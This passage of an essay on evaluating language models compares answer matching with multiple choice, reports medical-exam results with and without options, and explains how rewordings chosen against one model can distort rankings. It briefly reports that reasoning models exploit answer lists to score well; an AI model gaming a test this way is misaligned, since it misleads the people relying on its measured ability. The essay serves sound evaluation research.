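A more drastic remedy is to ask the barometer question without any answer options, so that no distractor can influence the answer. If the model writes "air pressure", a second model checks whether this means the same as the reference answer, "pressure".

Repairing the options has proved difficult. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to reduce faults in the original, including endings that reveal whether they are right. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right ending without seeing the beginning. It was right 93% of the time on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without options. It found that harder wrong options don't reliably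 stop models from exploiting the list of options, and that models trained to reason were especially good at exploiting it.

Chandak and colleagues call the free-response method answer matching. They first tested it on difficult competition mathematics, where a program can check written answers by fixed rules. Qwen2.5-7B answered the questions, and the researchers measured how closely each method's grading agreed with the program's. They used Scott's pi, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, in which 1 means perfect agreement.

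| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| Option-text scoring | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Written answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference | 0.72 |
| Written answer, matched to the reference by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Written answer, matched to the reference by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |

A tiny model given the reference answer graded far better than a model about 400 times its size without it. The low figures for multiple choice are harder to interpret, because the program and the matching models judged the same written answer, while the multiple-choice result came from a separate attempt at an easier task. The comparison shows that multiple choice is a poor measure of whether a model can produce an answer, but not that it is a poor measure of whether a model can recognise one.

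The researchers also had people grade four leading models' written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The larger matching models agreed with a human grader about as well as two humans agreed with each other. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the strongest judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted.

Rankings changed too. On the same filtered questions, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked higher when they had to write their own answers, while a version of Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs ranked lower. The best model in this mid-2025 comparison scored 60% on GPQA-Diamond without answer options.

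A common objection to using a second model as a grader is the cost. Across 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice, and less with a cheaper grader. Models wrote longer responses when they could see the options, because they often solved the problem first, found that their result wasn't listed, and started again. The comparison covers only models that write out their reasoning. Option-text scoring and letter probabilities need no written response, so a developer who uses them to track an unfinished model would pay more for free-form responses.

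Graders also make mistakes, and a model might score higher than it should by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Chandak and colleagues did not test for this. They found that rankings stayed stable with three different graders and saw no sign that graders gave unduly high marks to their own answers. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score, because a model that does well only when a language model grades it would then look suspicious.

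The most serious limitation of free responses is that many questions don't work without their options. "Which of these best describes a mineral?" has no single answer without the list. Removing such questions cut the researchers' sets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics, so an evaluator who switches to free responses may test a different mix of subjects from the original benchmark. I would therefore keep multiple choice for material that can't be converted. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) take a similar position in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, where they propose improving the format with methods from educational testing instead of abandoning it.

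### Medical questions with and without options

Removing the options doesn't always lower the score. *ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on medical exam questions in six multiple-choice formats and one open format. The multiple-choice versions changed the labels, moved the correct answer to D, required the model to pick the three wrong options, or replaced the correct answer with "None of the provided options". No version paraphrased an option.

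| Model | Open answers | Best multiple-choice format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 89.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Llama3-Med42-8B | 72.0% | 65.5% |
| MediPhi-3.8B | 72.1% | 63.3% |
| MedGemma-4B | 69.9% | 64.6% |

The three large models did better with answer options, and the three small ones did better without them. Cocchieri and colleagues suggest that distractors hinder small models more than they help.

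Lenient grading could explain part of the small models' advantage. One model matched each open answer to an original option, and people agreed with 95.5% of the matches they checked. A second model, which handled at most a tenth of the answers, could accept an answer that matched none of the options. A medical expert found about 81% of its decisions fully correct. If every error had favoured the tested model, open scores would be roughly six points too high, enough to erase MedGemma's advantage of 5.3 points but not MediPhi's of 8.8.

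The large models lost only four to five points without options, while Nananukul and Kejriwal found a 31-point loss on other medical questions. Different questions and models could account for some of the gap. But Cocchieri and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite each question to make sense without options and discard those it couldn't convert. Their grader could accept valid answers that weren't among the original options. The measured benefit of seeing options therefore depends partly on how much work goes into preparing and grading the version without them.

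GPT-4.1 kept 1,259 of 1,273 questions from a medical exam, whereas the human graders in the answer-matching study rejected more than half of theirs. The medical questions include long patient histories, which probably narrow down the answer. GPT-4.1 may also have kept too many questions, and the researchers checked only a subset of its conversions by hand.

### Rewordings aimed at one model

Every remedy requires someone to choose the wordings, and that choice can favour one model over another. Suppose two models have equal knowledge, and each has a 10% chance of failing any given rewording of an item. An evaluator writes five rewordings of each item, tries them on the first model and keeps one that it fails, if there is one. The first model will then fail 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of the items. If the two models' failures are unrelated, the second will still fail only 10%, so the test will show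 a 31-point gap despite their equal knowledge.

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, showed that choosing wording to make one model fail can change a real ranking. They edited the questions and instructions of 285 MMLU items and left the options alone. Qwen2-7B originally scored 74% and Llama-3.1-8B 69%. After word replacements chosen to make Qwen fail, Qwen scored 52% and Llama 60%. An evaluator could do the same with distractors, since they can also be worded in many ways.

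This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. An evaluator may try new distractors on whatever model is at hand and keep the ones that "work", or a company may discard variants as faulty after its own model fails them. To prevent this, evaluators should finalize the variants before running any of the models they want to compare, and exclude any model used to select them. When they score each model by its best paraphrase, the selected wording can differ between models, so they should instead set the list of candidates and the selection rule in advance.

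### What to report

Readers can judge a distractor stress test only if its authors state:

- which items they used, and how they checked the original keys
- whether they changed the meaning, length or style of the distractors, and whether the stem, key and order stayed the same
- who or what wrote the variants, how many they rejected, and how many faults reviewers found in a random sample
- how they chose among the variants, and which models they had already run by then
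- the exact model versions, prompts, scoring method and reasoning settings
- accuracy before and after, the number of flips in each direction, and a confidence interval calculated over items
- the results of the control runs, and option-only accuracy with the old and the new distractors
- where others can find the full set of variants and item-by-item answers, or why they are private
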